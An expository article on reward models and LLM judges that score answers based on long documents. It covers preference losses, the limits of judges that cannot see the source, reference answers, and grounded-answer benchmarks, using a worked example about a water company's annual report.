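# Reward models for responses grounded in long documents

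## What a reward model has to judge when the answer rests on a long document

A reward model scores a language model's responses as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use the scores to train a language model, by reinforcing high-scoring responses, or to pick the best of several responses to one question. Formally, a reward model is a function r(c, q, y) that maps a context c, a question q and a response y to a number. The context is the text supplied with the question, on which the answer must be based, such as a contract, a novel, a company's accounts or a program's source files. Much of the literature merges c and q into a single prompt x. The distinction hardly matters for a prompt of a few hundred words, but it matters a great deal when the context runs to a hundred thousand words, because the passages that determine whether y is right may fill only a few lines and lie far apart.

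An imaginary water company publishes a 200-page annual report of about 100,000 words, or 133,000 tokens (the units in which language models read text, each roughly three quarters of an English word). A user asks how much the company's maintenance spending changed between 2023 and 2024, and why. A table on page 38 lists 48 million euros for 2023 and 60 million for 2024. A note on page 171 corrects the 2024 figure to 54 million, because 6 million of the 60 million went on new equipment. The report attributes the increase to storm damage (page 95) and a rise in contractors' rates (page 120).

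Response A is polished and includes a sentence of background on the company's strategy. It gives the rise in spending as 25 percent, from 48 to 60 million, and attributes it to storms. Response B, in two flat sentences, gives the rise as 12.5 percent, from 48 to 54 million, and attributes it to storm damage and higher contractors' rates. B is the better response, but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording of either one.

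### Learning a score from pairs

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, that is, two responses to one prompt with a label for the better one. The usual bridge from such labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, with the prompt split into c and q, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

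P(y₁ over y₂) = exp r(c, q, y₁) / ( exp r(c, q, y₁) + exp r(c, q, y₂) ) = σ( r(c, q, y₁) − r(c, q, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Training then minimises the loss

L = −E log σ( r(c, q, y⁺) − r(c, q, y⁻) )

in which y⁺ is the better response of a pair, y⁻ the worse, and E the average over all pairs. If the model scores B one point above A, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.73 and incurs a loss of 0.31. With the two scores swapped the loss is 1.31.

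The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding a quantity that depends only on c and q to the scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so an answer that scores 4 on one report is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The loss also doesn't require the model to use c. If the better response in the training pairs is usually also longer or more polished, a model can reduce the loss substantially using only q and y.

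With a reward model in hand, the standard procedure trains the policy (the language model that is learning from the rewards) by reinforcement learning. It seeks the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the separate reward model. For any reward r, the best policy under this objective is

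π(y | c, q) = π₀(y | c, q) · exp( r(c, q, y) / β ) / Z(c, q)

where Z is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to compute. Solving for the reward gives r = β log( π / π₀ ) + β log Z. Since Z depends on the prompt alone, it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

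L = −E log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | c, q) / π₀(y⁺ | c, q) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | c, q) / π₀(y⁻ | c, q) ) )

Each DPO training step makes the preferred response y⁺ more likely relative to the rejected response y⁻, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still requires a label for which response is better. With long documents, that label often comes from a reward model, so errors in its scores affect the policy under DPO too.

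### Kinds of reward model

A discriminative reward model outputs a number and no text. In the usual design, described in *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained language model takes the prompt and response as input, and a linear layer turns its final internal representation into a single score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also classifies implicit rewards from likelihood ratios, such as DPO's β log( π / π₀ ), as discriminative.

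A generative reward model generates its verdict as text. In the simplest version, it takes both responses as input and is trained to output the letter of the better one, with the loss −E log p(correct letter | c, q, y₁, y₂). Newer versions generate an analysis before the verdict. An LLM judge is a general language model that does the same job without special training, using a prompt that explains how to score.

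None of the three has a clear lead in accuracy. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report average scores on two benchmarks of short texts: 79.6 percent for the best LLM judge they compared (GPT-4o, a model from 2024), 80.6 for the best discriminative model and 81.5 for their own generative one. The three differ more in use. Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, and a generative model that compares pairs does not directly produce one. Developers have used the probability of the verdict letter, but Wang and colleagues point out that this probability often collapses when the model reasons before deciding, and is then a poor measure of how much better one response is. They instead count wins among a group of sampled responses, which raised the trained policy's result on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8 to 41.3 percent.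 For the water company's report, this method would take a lot of computation because every comparison includes 133,000 tokens of context.

Generative models seem to have a great advantage here because their written analysis can point to page 171, but that analysis may be unreliable even when the verdict is correct. When Chen and colleagues trained a generative model only on the correctness of its final verdict, the share of correct verdicts rose from 72.8 to 74.9 percent, but the accuracy of its judgments on individual criteria, which are its grounds for the verdict, fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. Training that also rewarded the individual judgments and guided the choice of criteria raised the two figures to 76.7 and 65.8 percent. The experiment did not involve long documents, but an analysis that cites page 38 could likewise be a justification added to a verdict the model had reached on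 style.

### Helpfulness, faithfulness and completeness

In *LongReward*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) distinguish several qualities that people value in a response to a long text. A helpful response is relevant and informative and meets the requirements of the question. Faithfulness is how well the context supports the statements in the response. Completeness is how fully the response covers the material in the context that the question calls for.

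A reward model can judge helpfulness in this narrow sense from q and y alone, because the accuracy of the statements is judged separately. A and B are about equally helpful, and A might well score higher. Faithfulness and completeness depend on how the response relates to the context, so the reward model can't judge them from the response alone.

Faithfulness to a source is also different from truth. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They separated intrinsic errors, which misstate something in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something absent from it. In one example, a model dates a London mayoral election to 2016, which is correct but appears nowhere in the article. The researchers accepted such additions where they improve a summary, but more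 than 90 percent of the extrinsic material in their sample was wrong.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of answers about supplied documents, fails a response if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt. This strict rule seems better for a reward model than a looser one, because it makes the prompt the only authority and keeps the judge's own beliefs about the subject out of the score.

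The two qualities take different amounts of reading to judge. One conflicting passage is enough to contradict a statement, so a reader can refute A's figure with the note on page 171 alone. To establish that A leaves out a cause, the reader has to find every cause the report gives, which means reading all the parts relevant to the question, because a complete response must cover them all.

Pure inventions are like omissions in this respect. If A had credited part of the increase to a new safety law that the report never mentions, no single passage would have exposed the error. Similarly, one of the judge prompts used by Jacovi and colleagues requires an excerpt for each sentence that the judge labels supported or contradictory, but not for a sentence that it labels unsupported.

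Rewarding faithfulness alone can also encourage evasive answers. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise why a company's revenue fell, where the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully faithful but useless. They therefore added a check on whether a response meets the request, and tried it with three LLM judges from 2024, each with and without the document. All three judges did better without the document on macro-F1, which weighs accepted and rejected responses equally (60.9 against 58.1, 56.3 against 47.6, and 55.2 against 50.6).

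This only loosely fits the view that helpfulness can be judged without context, since plain accuracy was the same or slightly higher with the document and none of the scores is good. Judging helpfulness without the document catches only responses that are visibly empty. Response A gives a figure and a cause, and a judge would need the report to know that it leaves out a second cause.

### Ignoring the report, reading all of it, or selecting parts

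The design that takes the least compute leaves out the context and scores y from q alone. A judge that works this way is a blind judge, and the same judge with the context is an informed judge. Zhang and colleagues used a blind reward model as a baseline because its input limit left no room for the long text. A blind judge of the two responses can use only style and plausibility to choose between 54 and 60 million. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, think existing reward models generally neglect a response's consistency with a long context in favor of properties of the response itself, such as safety.

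An informed judge can instead read the whole document. The FACTS Grounding judges do this with documents that average 2,500 tokens and reach 32,000 at most. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the same prompts and updated the judge models. The input then contains all the evidence, but the judge may not use it. In the water company's case, the judge has to connect a table with a note 133 pages later, despite a large amount of distractor text (context that does not bear on the question), in a report four times as long as the longest FACTS document.

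The remaining design selects parts of the document, for instance by searching for the passages most similar to each statement in the response. The judge then has little to read, but the score can't reflect anything the search misses. A search on A's claim of 60 million euros would probably find page 38, which agrees with A. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a statement missing from the response can't be used as a search query. LongReward therefore searches for passages when it scores faithfulness, but goes through every part of the document when it scores completeness.

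### Why human labels are scarce

People can judge which response is better, but this takes them a long time when the source is a whole book. OpenAI tried it with novels before language models could read them in one piece. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) found that a labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write a summary. They estimated that in the time it could take to collect 100,000 labels on short passages, labelers would have covered at most 2,000 books.

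So their model, a version of GPT-3 that could take in 2,048 tokens, summarised short sections, then summarised the concatenated summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, labelers compared two summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence. The first two criteria are similar to completeness and faithfulness. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used its scores to train the summariser with reinforcement learning.

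The saving came from having labelers judge each summary only against its direct input, which might be a few pages or a set of earlier summaries. In *Pride and Prejudice* a character asks for the heroine's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only the local passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeler with the same passage would have had no grounds for marking this down. Wu and colleagues also mention mystery novels, where a detail becomes important only later, and themes that develop through details too minor for any chapter summary to include. They considered letting labelers consult the original text but put it off because of the models' input limits and the extra work for labelers.

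For the final test, two labelers read the full text of each of 40 popular books published in 2020. They agreed nearly 80 percent of the time on which model-written summary was better. Over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, but on average its summaries scored well below the human ones.

*LongEval* (2023) surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarization and found that 73 percent reported no human evaluation of model-written summaries. Those that did had low agreement between annotators. Annotators agreed more when they judged smaller units of text. When they marked single clauses, the standard deviation of faithfulness scores between them fell from 18.5 to 6.8, but someone still has to find the evidence for each clause.

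### Long context and long output

Two recent benchmarks have names that suggest the present subject and test something else. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, examine reward models on long responses, about 3,000 tokens on average, to requests for essays, chat, mathematical reasoning and the like. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, go further with LongJudgeBench, where the texts under judgment average 9,250 tokens and experts supplied the reference verdicts. (They object that most labels in Long-form RewardBench come from LLM judges, which makes it a doubtful test of LLM judges.)

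In both cases the response, y, is long. The judge has to assess organisation, consistency between sections and coverage of subtopics, and it can find most of what it needs in the response. When the context, c, is long, y may be as short as response B. Findings about one kind of length do not necessarily apply to the other. Huang and colleagues planted errors in responses and found that discriminative models coped well as the responses grew longer, while the accuracy of generative models depended on length and on the position of the error. They did not vary the length of a source document. Some tasks involve both difficulties, as when a user wants a forty-page digest of the water company's report and a judge must check each of the digest's several hundred statements against the original.

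## Scoring an answer with and without sight of the document

Suppose the water company's report had lacked the note on page 171 and the passage about contractors' rates on page 120. Response A, which gives a rise of 25 percent and attributes it to storms, would then be right, and response B would contain a wrong figure and an invented cause. A blind judge gets the same input in both cases and ranks A and B the same way, so its ranking is wrong for one of the two reports.

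On a test made up entirely of such cases, every blind judge gets the same score. Let each question and pair of responses appear twice, once with a document c that makes y₁ better and once with a document c′ that makes y₂ better. A blind judge that picks y₁ with probability p does so whichever document applies, and its expected accuracy is

½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

Since p drops out, nothing that affects p can matter, including the judge's size, its knowledge and how long it reasons. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) express the same limit in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* using the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that says processing a signal can't restore information the signal doesn't carry.

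They also state what a judge would need. Suppose it receives some extract or summary h(c) in place of the document, and let a(y, c) record whether response y is acceptable given c. The extract is adequate if

h(c) = h(c′) implies a(y, c) = a(y, c′) for every response y

or in words, if two documents that call for different verdicts never yield the same extract. This is a weaker demand than reading everything. For the question about maintenance spending, four short passages out of 200 pages would do, provided the judge also knows that the other pages give no further cause. A blind judge has an empty extract, which is the same for every document.

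### What a blind judge can still get right

Ordinary test sets are not balanced in this way, and a blind judge can be right more than half the time on them. Let s be the probability that y₁ is the better response, given only the question and the two responses. The best possible blind judge picks y₁ whenever s is above ½, and it is right with probability max(s, 1 − s). If the responses name Paris and Lyon as the capital of France, s is close to 1, because hardly any document would support Lyon. If they give a company's maintenance spending as 60 and 54 million euros, s is close to ½. World knowledge therefore helps a blind judge to the extent that documents repeat what is generally known, but people seldom need a model to read a long document to find such facts.

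A model can also guess the answer from a claim's wording. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied FEVER, a dataset of claims that a passage of evidence supports, refutes or leaves open. A model given only the claims reached 61.7 percent accuracy, against 33.3 percent for always guessing the same label. Annotators had often made false claims by negating true ones, and 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labeled "refuted". To estimate how much world knowledge contributed, the researchers trained a simpler claim-only model twice, once with word representations learned from outside text and once with random ones. The two versions scored 57.3 and 54.1 percent. World knowledge therefore seemed to contribute little, but language models now contain far more of it than the word representations of 2019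 did, so the result would probably be different today.

Schuster and colleagues then built a balanced test of the kind described above. For each of 239 claims with evidence, they wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence. They combined these with the originals into 956 pairs, so that each claim appears once with text that supports it and once with text that refutes it. For example, the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor appears with a sentence that calls him English and with an edited sentence that calls him American. Prior knowledge of Roth gives a judge no advantage on average, because it leads to the right answer for the first pair and the wrong answer for the second.

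World knowledge is of little help with questions about fiction. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. An LLM judge chose correctly 48 percent of the time without the story and 92.5 percent of the time with it. People without the story chose correctly 60 percent of the time. The study was mainly about debate, in which two models that have the story argue for opposite answers and may quote from it. An LLM judge that saw only the arguments and the verified quotations reached 76 percent, so a judge can recover a good part of the gap from passages that others select for it. The stories are about a twentieth of the length of the water company's report.

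### Changing only what the judge sees

Kumar and colleagues tested blind and informed judges on seven public datasets, each with its own ground truth. The datasets cover question answering, summarization, translation, instruction following, arithmetic and single-claim verification. In the paired tests, the prompts for the blind and informed judges differed only in the block that held the source. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from Google. On two datasets, they also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8, both from Anthropic. The highest list price among the three models is 10 to 17 times the lowest.

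LLM-AggreFact contains claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. On 1,100 of them, the three judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The more expensive model had almost no advantage without the document.

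The second comparison used RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved passages, with errors marked by annotators. The judges had to quote any text they thought was wrong, and their F1 scores combine the share of the marked text they quoted with the share of their quoted text that was marked. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest blind judge at 0.217, well below the 0.336 that Gemini 2.5 Flash reached with the passages. Even the highest score, from an informed judge, was only 0.476. In answers with no errors, the blind judges flagged 73 to 80 percent of the text, compared with 25 to 57 percent for the informed judges.

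The blind judges were mostly too harsh, even though they couldn't see contradictions with the document. On news summaries from the dataset FRANK, the blind Gemini judge flagged 93 percent of the erroneous sentences and also 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31 percent of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the erroneous ones, and balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769. All of the improvement came from flagging fewer correct sentences. A reward model that behaved like the blind judge would penalize good responses about as readily as bad ones.

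A judge that can't see the document misses some errors because they look like good answers. In an example from RAGTruth, a user asks for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and replies that the cost can't be determined from them. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only this answer, and it found no fault in any of three runs. The answer is fluent, and it is what a careful system should write when the information is missing. When the same judge was also shown the passages, it flagged the answer, citing the first passage, which gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly up to $400 or $500.

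The same answer would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned prices. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from such pairs. Each question comes with a context that contains the answer and a minimally edited one that lacks it, so the right reply changes from an answer to an admission that the context doesn't contain one. The benchmark was used to test models that write answers, not judges. The best of 39 models made the right choice with both contexts for 74.7 percent of the questions, and most models erred by answering when they should have abstained. The same pairs could also test judges, which would have to choose between the answer and the abstention. A judge that couldn't see the context would score exactly half.

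It is less certain how many more errors an informed judge finds than how many false complaints it avoids. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, the judge found 65 percent of them blind and 91 percent informed when a small language model decided whether a complaint referred to a marked error. When Kumar and colleagues instead counted an error as found if any of the judge's quotations overlapped it, the share went from 95 to 92 percent. The second method is a poor measure of whether the judge found anything, because a blind judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap nearly every error in it. Still, the size of the gain depends on the matching method. The LLM-AggreFact and F1 results above are stronger evidence because they don't involve this matching step.

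The source also didn't help everywhere. In translations from English into German and Russian, showing the judge the original sentence lowered the share of errors it found by 7 and 11 points. On dialogues from the dataset HaluEval, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639. On what Kumar and colleagues call long-document summarisation, also from HaluEval, it rose from 0.689 to 0.700, which is within noise. They think the judge can't use a source that long. This is a guess, because they didn't vary the length, and giving the judge only selected passages didn't raise the score either.

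There are other reasons for caution. The three researchers work for a company, Hosho, and before the runs they recorded 83 predictions in a private repository, where outsiders can't check the dates. Of the 81 that they tested, 32 reached the numerical bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, including all those that tried to derive from information theory how much a judge would gain on a particular item. The contrast between blind and informed judges held up much better than the theory around it. And most of their sources are single sentences, retrieved passages or news articles, far shorter than a book. (They did surround a source with distractor text, and in another test cut it down to a few sentences, but on the same small scale.)

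### When a reference answer helps

Many evaluation pipelines already have a correct answer to each question and could show the judge that short answer instead of a long document. Kumar and colleagues tested this on two kinds of task, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| What the judge has | News summaries (FRANK) | Questions with one answer (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|
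| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the news summaries, the reference was a good summary written by a person. The judge did no better with only this reference than with neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article made the judge worse, raising the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31 percent to 70 percent.

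The likely reason is that good summaries of the same article can include different things. A sentence can be faithful to the article but have no counterpart in the reference, and a judge that compares the two will mark it as unsupported. It is less clear why the judge relies on the reference when it also has the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts of the same form is easier than searching an article for a passage that may not exist. They did not test this, but the judge's errors with both texts resembled its errors with the reference alone much more than its errors with the article alone.

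Questions with a single correct answer leave no room for such differences, and on these the judge did better with the reference than with the source. Part of the advantage arises because a correct response repeats the reference almost word for word, which makes it easy to recognise. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88 percent) than with the source (85 percent). The researchers added this exploratory test after their planned ones, though two repetitions gave nearly the same figures.

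The question about the water company contains both kinds of task. A reference answer that gives the rise as 12.5 percent would settle the dispute over the figure, with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to read the report. But a judge who scores a forty-page digest of the same report against a reference digest could mark down every true statement that the reference's author left out. This problem is more common with long documents because there is more to choose from.

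The wrong source also makes a judge less reliable. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the passages for a RAGTruth question with those from another item, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. It also caught more of the marked errors than it did with no passages, 76 against 61 percent, but apparently only because it complained more. A pipeline that retrieves irrelevant passages from a long document could cause the same problem.

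### Revising an answer on a blind judge's advice

The model that wrote a response can also use a judge's complaints to revise it. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a set of prompts whose requirements, such as length, format or the use of certain words, a program can check. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses, which together met 84 percent of 1,664 requirements. One revision based on an informed judge's advice raised this to 88 percent, while one based on a blind judge's advice lowered it to 70 percent. When told to revise without any advice, the models met 87 percent.

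Following the blind judge's advice, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as violated. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the models broke while editing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the researchers repeated the loop with fresh judgments, and the share of satisfied requirements fell from 85 percent to 73, 71 and 68 percent over three rounds.

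This judge had less information than most blind judges, because it was given the response without even the instruction. In a later test, the judge was given the user's request but not the specific requirements, as happens when a developer puts them in a separate set of instructions, and its advice still lowered the score by 8 points. The closest analogue to a missing document is the loop on HaluEval's questions, where the blind judge had the question and lacked only the supporting text. There, the share of correct answers fell from 77 to 73 percent. Telling the model to revise without advice lowered it almost as much, to 74 percent, so much of the loss may come from asking a model to reconsider an answer that was already right.

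Arithmetic problems support this reading. A bare instruction to revise lowered the share of correct solutions from 88 to 69 percent, while a blind judge's advice lowered it to 85 percent. Even the informed Gemini judge's advice lowered it slightly, to 86 percent. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed advice improved the results on all three datasets, by 7, 16 and 6 points, while blind advice again made all three worse. A judge seems to need the source to give useful advice here, but its complaints must also be accurate. None of these loops updated a model's weights. The reward model that ignored the context in the LongReward study is a closer case for how blind scores affect training.

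### Having the text and not using it

A balanced test can also reveal when a judge ignores the document it has been given. Schuster and colleagues ran three fact-checking models on their new pairs, with the evidence provided. The best system from the FEVER competition scored 81.8 percent on the original supported and refuted claims and 58.7 percent on the new ones. The models had learned to look mainly at the claim because they could do well in training that way. Giving extra weight to training examples that broke the link between wording and label raised the other two models' accuracy by only about 3 points.

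Reward models for mathematics show something similar. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a small discriminative reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were correct 66.5 percent of the time with the problem statement and 66.1 percent without it. A single solution without any selection was correct 64.4 percent of the time. So most of the reward model's small benefit didn't depend on seeing the problem.

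The model seems to have made some use of the question, because its scores changed much more when Xu and colleagues altered the numbers in the problem or substituted another problem. A worked solution also tends to repeat the figures it starts from, so the problem statement adds little. Responses to a long report do not reproduce the report in this way. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model's success at picking good responses does not prove that it uses its whole prompt.

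General language models also bring their own beliefs to the task, which makes scoring harder. Kumar and colleagues expected a blind judge of HaluEval's answers to do worse without the question, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790. The judge flagged 54 percent of the correct answers when it saw the question, compared with 20 percent when it saw only the answer. They attribute this to the judge coming up with its own answer to the question and using it as a reference. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause isn't certain.

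In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested whether LLM judges grade by the reference answer they are given, even when it is wrong. They took short factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one, either drawn at random from the same dataset or chosen to be plausible. They then asked 13 LLM judges to grade responses by the reference provided, so a response that agreed with a wrong reference should still have passed. With randomly chosen references, GPT-4o passed only 14 to 43 percent of the responses that agreed with them, depending on the dataset. In one example, the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the reference and the response name the actor Bing Russell. In its written reasoning, the judge rejects the reference, gives Shere Khan as the correct answer, and concludes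 that the response is incorrect.

The pattern of errors suggests that the judges' own knowledge was the cause. The problem almost disappeared when the substituted reference matched what a judge believed. It was also milder for questions about facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are presumably weaker. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to go only by the reference reduced the loss of accuracy on science questions from 49 to 34 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

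GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, was hardly affected and passed more than 98 percent of the responses that agreed with a random reference. The failure is therefore not inherent in LLM judges, but size alone did not prevent it, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones of the same family. Lee and colleagues tested only short question answering, where one could defend a judge that rejects Bing Russell as an answer. That defence does not apply to questions about a contract with unusual terms or a novel that departs from history, because the document is the only authority on what is right.

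Newer judges can fail in the opposite way, by trusting a short piece of supplied text over the documents. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) examined answers that cite an outdated internet standard. The researchers showed each judge the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement, after removing any sentence that said one replaced the other. In 24 of the cases, they also tried adding one line from an incomplete register, which wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

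| Judge | Texts only | With the register's line | With the line and a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

In most of the missed cases, the judge passed the answer without comment. Changing the register's line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost catches. The warning restored them for three of the four judges, but it also brought back the false alarms those judges had raised from the texts alone. GPT-5.5, for instance, wrongly reported 8 of 48 valid older standards as replaced when it had the warning, and none when it had the register's line without the warning. Shah and colleagues interpret this as the judges returning to judging from the texts alone, rather than getting better at weighing the texts against the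 register.

The ranking of the judges means little because the test had only 24 cases from a single collection, but when the researchers omitted a different set of entries from the register, every judge again missed cases it had otherwise caught. These judges compared two abstracts, whereas the correction in the water company's report is one note in 200 pages. A pipeline that attaches an automatic summary or a list of known corrections to the document could similarly make its judge less likely to look for that note.

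## Benchmarks of paired answers to questions about supplied text

Removing the document shows whether a judge's verdicts depend on it, but a developer choosing a reward model also needs to know how often each candidate is right. Benchmarks of paired answers measure this as the share of pairs in which the reward model picks the response labelled as better. Two benchmarks from 2025 test answers that must be based on a supplied text. ContextualJudgeBench has carefully built pairs but short contexts. Long-RewardBench has contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of the water company's report, but its labels are rougher and some of its published scores are easy to misread.

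### Which criterion comes first

Separate scores for faithfulness and completeness don't settle which response is better when one is more faithful and the other more complete. ContextualJudgeBench, which Xu, Bansal and colleagues introduced in *Does Context Matter?* in March 2025, therefore applies its criteria in a fixed order. The judge first considers refusals, preferring a response that declines to answer if the context doesn't contain the answer and one that answers if it does. If both responses answer, the judge prefers the more faithful one. If they are equally faithful, it prefers the more complete one, and conciseness breaks any remaining tie.

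Each criterion applies only when responses tie on the earlier ones. Response B beats response A on faithfulness because the note on page 171 contradicts A's figure of 60 million euros. A third response that gave the rise as 12.5 percent but listed no causes would also beat A on faithfulness, although A covers more of what the user asked. The third response would lose to B on completeness.

To see whether people rank answers this way, Xu and colleagues examined 411 pairs of summaries that annotators had scored on each quality and overall. The summary with the higher overall score was at least as factual as the other in 94 percent of pairs, left out less in 89 percent, and had less irrelevant material in 74 percent. Among the 301 pairs that were equally factual, it left out less in 91 percent and had less irrelevant material in 79 percent. These results support the order, but annotators who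 weighed all three qualities together and cared most about facts would produce similar numbers. A strict order also ranks a nearly empty response above a rich one with a single small error, which few users would want.

The benchmark has 2,000 pairs in eight splits of about 250. Two splits cover refusals, one with answerable questions and one with unanswerable ones. Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness each have a split for question answering and one for summaries. Where existing datasets had human ratings, Xu and colleagues paired responses that differed clearly on one criterion. Elsewhere, they had a strong language model write or alter one response in the pair. To make an answer less complete, for instance, the model deleted the lines tied to some of the citations and expanded the rest, keeping the answer faithful and about the same length. To make an answer less concise, it inserted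 quotations from the context.

The contexts in ContextualJudgeBench average 1,048 tokens, and the longest has nearly 10,000. Split averages range from 414 tokens for faithfulness in question answering to 1,754 for faithfulness in summaries. The water company's report is more than a hundred times as long as the average context. The benchmark therefore tests whether a judge can apply the right criterion to a text short enough for it to process easily.

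### Verdicts in both orders

Many LLM judges favor whichever response comes first or second. Xu and colleagues ran every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a judge as correct only if it picked the better response both times. They call this measure consistent accuracy, and random guessing scores 25 percent on it.

It is possible to convert it into ordinary accuracy. When a judge changes its pick with the order, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. If c is the consistent accuracy and k the share of pairs on which the judge makes the same pick in both orders, the average accuracy of a single verdict is

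a = c + (1 − k) / 2

The best model, OpenAI's o1, had a consistent accuracy of 55.3 percent. If it picked the same answer in both orders for, say, 80 percent of the pairs, its accuracy on a single verdict would be 65.3 percent, which is well above chance but poor for a model whose verdicts will be used to train another model.

The table shows the consistent accuracy, in percent, of two general models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two 70-billion-parameter models trained as judges.

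| Split | o1 | GPT-4o | SFRJudge-70B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, answerable | 96.0 | 64.0 | 87.6 | 82.4 |
| Refusals, unanswerable | 48.4 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 11.2 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 68.0 | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 47.6 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 39.6 | 40.8 | 36.8 |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 56.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 |
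| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 12.9 | 44.7 | 21.6 |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 22.5 | 36.1 | 27.9 |
| All | 55.3 | 45.8 | 51.4 | 39.6 |

The two refusal splits are most informative when read together. A blind judge that always preferred an answer to a refusal would score 100 percent on the answerable questions and 0 on the unanswerable ones, an average of 50. Skywork-Critic-70B averages 46.8, so its 82.4 percent on answerable questions is no evidence that it looked for the answer in the context. The average for o1 is 72.2. (The two splits use different questions, so they only approximate a balanced test.)

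In the split that tests conciseness in question answering, o1 did worse than random guessing. The better responses average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281, and o1 mostly chose the longer one. Whether this is a mistake is debatable, because the extra material often consists of accurate quotations from the context, which some users would want. The labels depend on how the benchmark orders its criteria, so part of o1's low overall score reflects a difference in preference. Without the two conciseness splits, o1 averages 66.7 percent.

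Xu and colleagues also tried giving the judges only the criterion that mattered for each pair. This helped somewhat on conciseness and on unanswerable questions but changed little overall. Voting helped even less. A majority of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, because the judges hardly agreed with each other beyond chance, and taking the majority of ten verdicts from one judge also had little effect. MiniCheck, a model with 7 billion parameters trained only to detect unsupported statements, did better at that task. It scored 83.2 percent on faithfulness in question answering and 70.4 percent on faithfulness in summaries, where o1 scored 59.2 percent, but only 20.4 percent on refusals of unanswerable questions.

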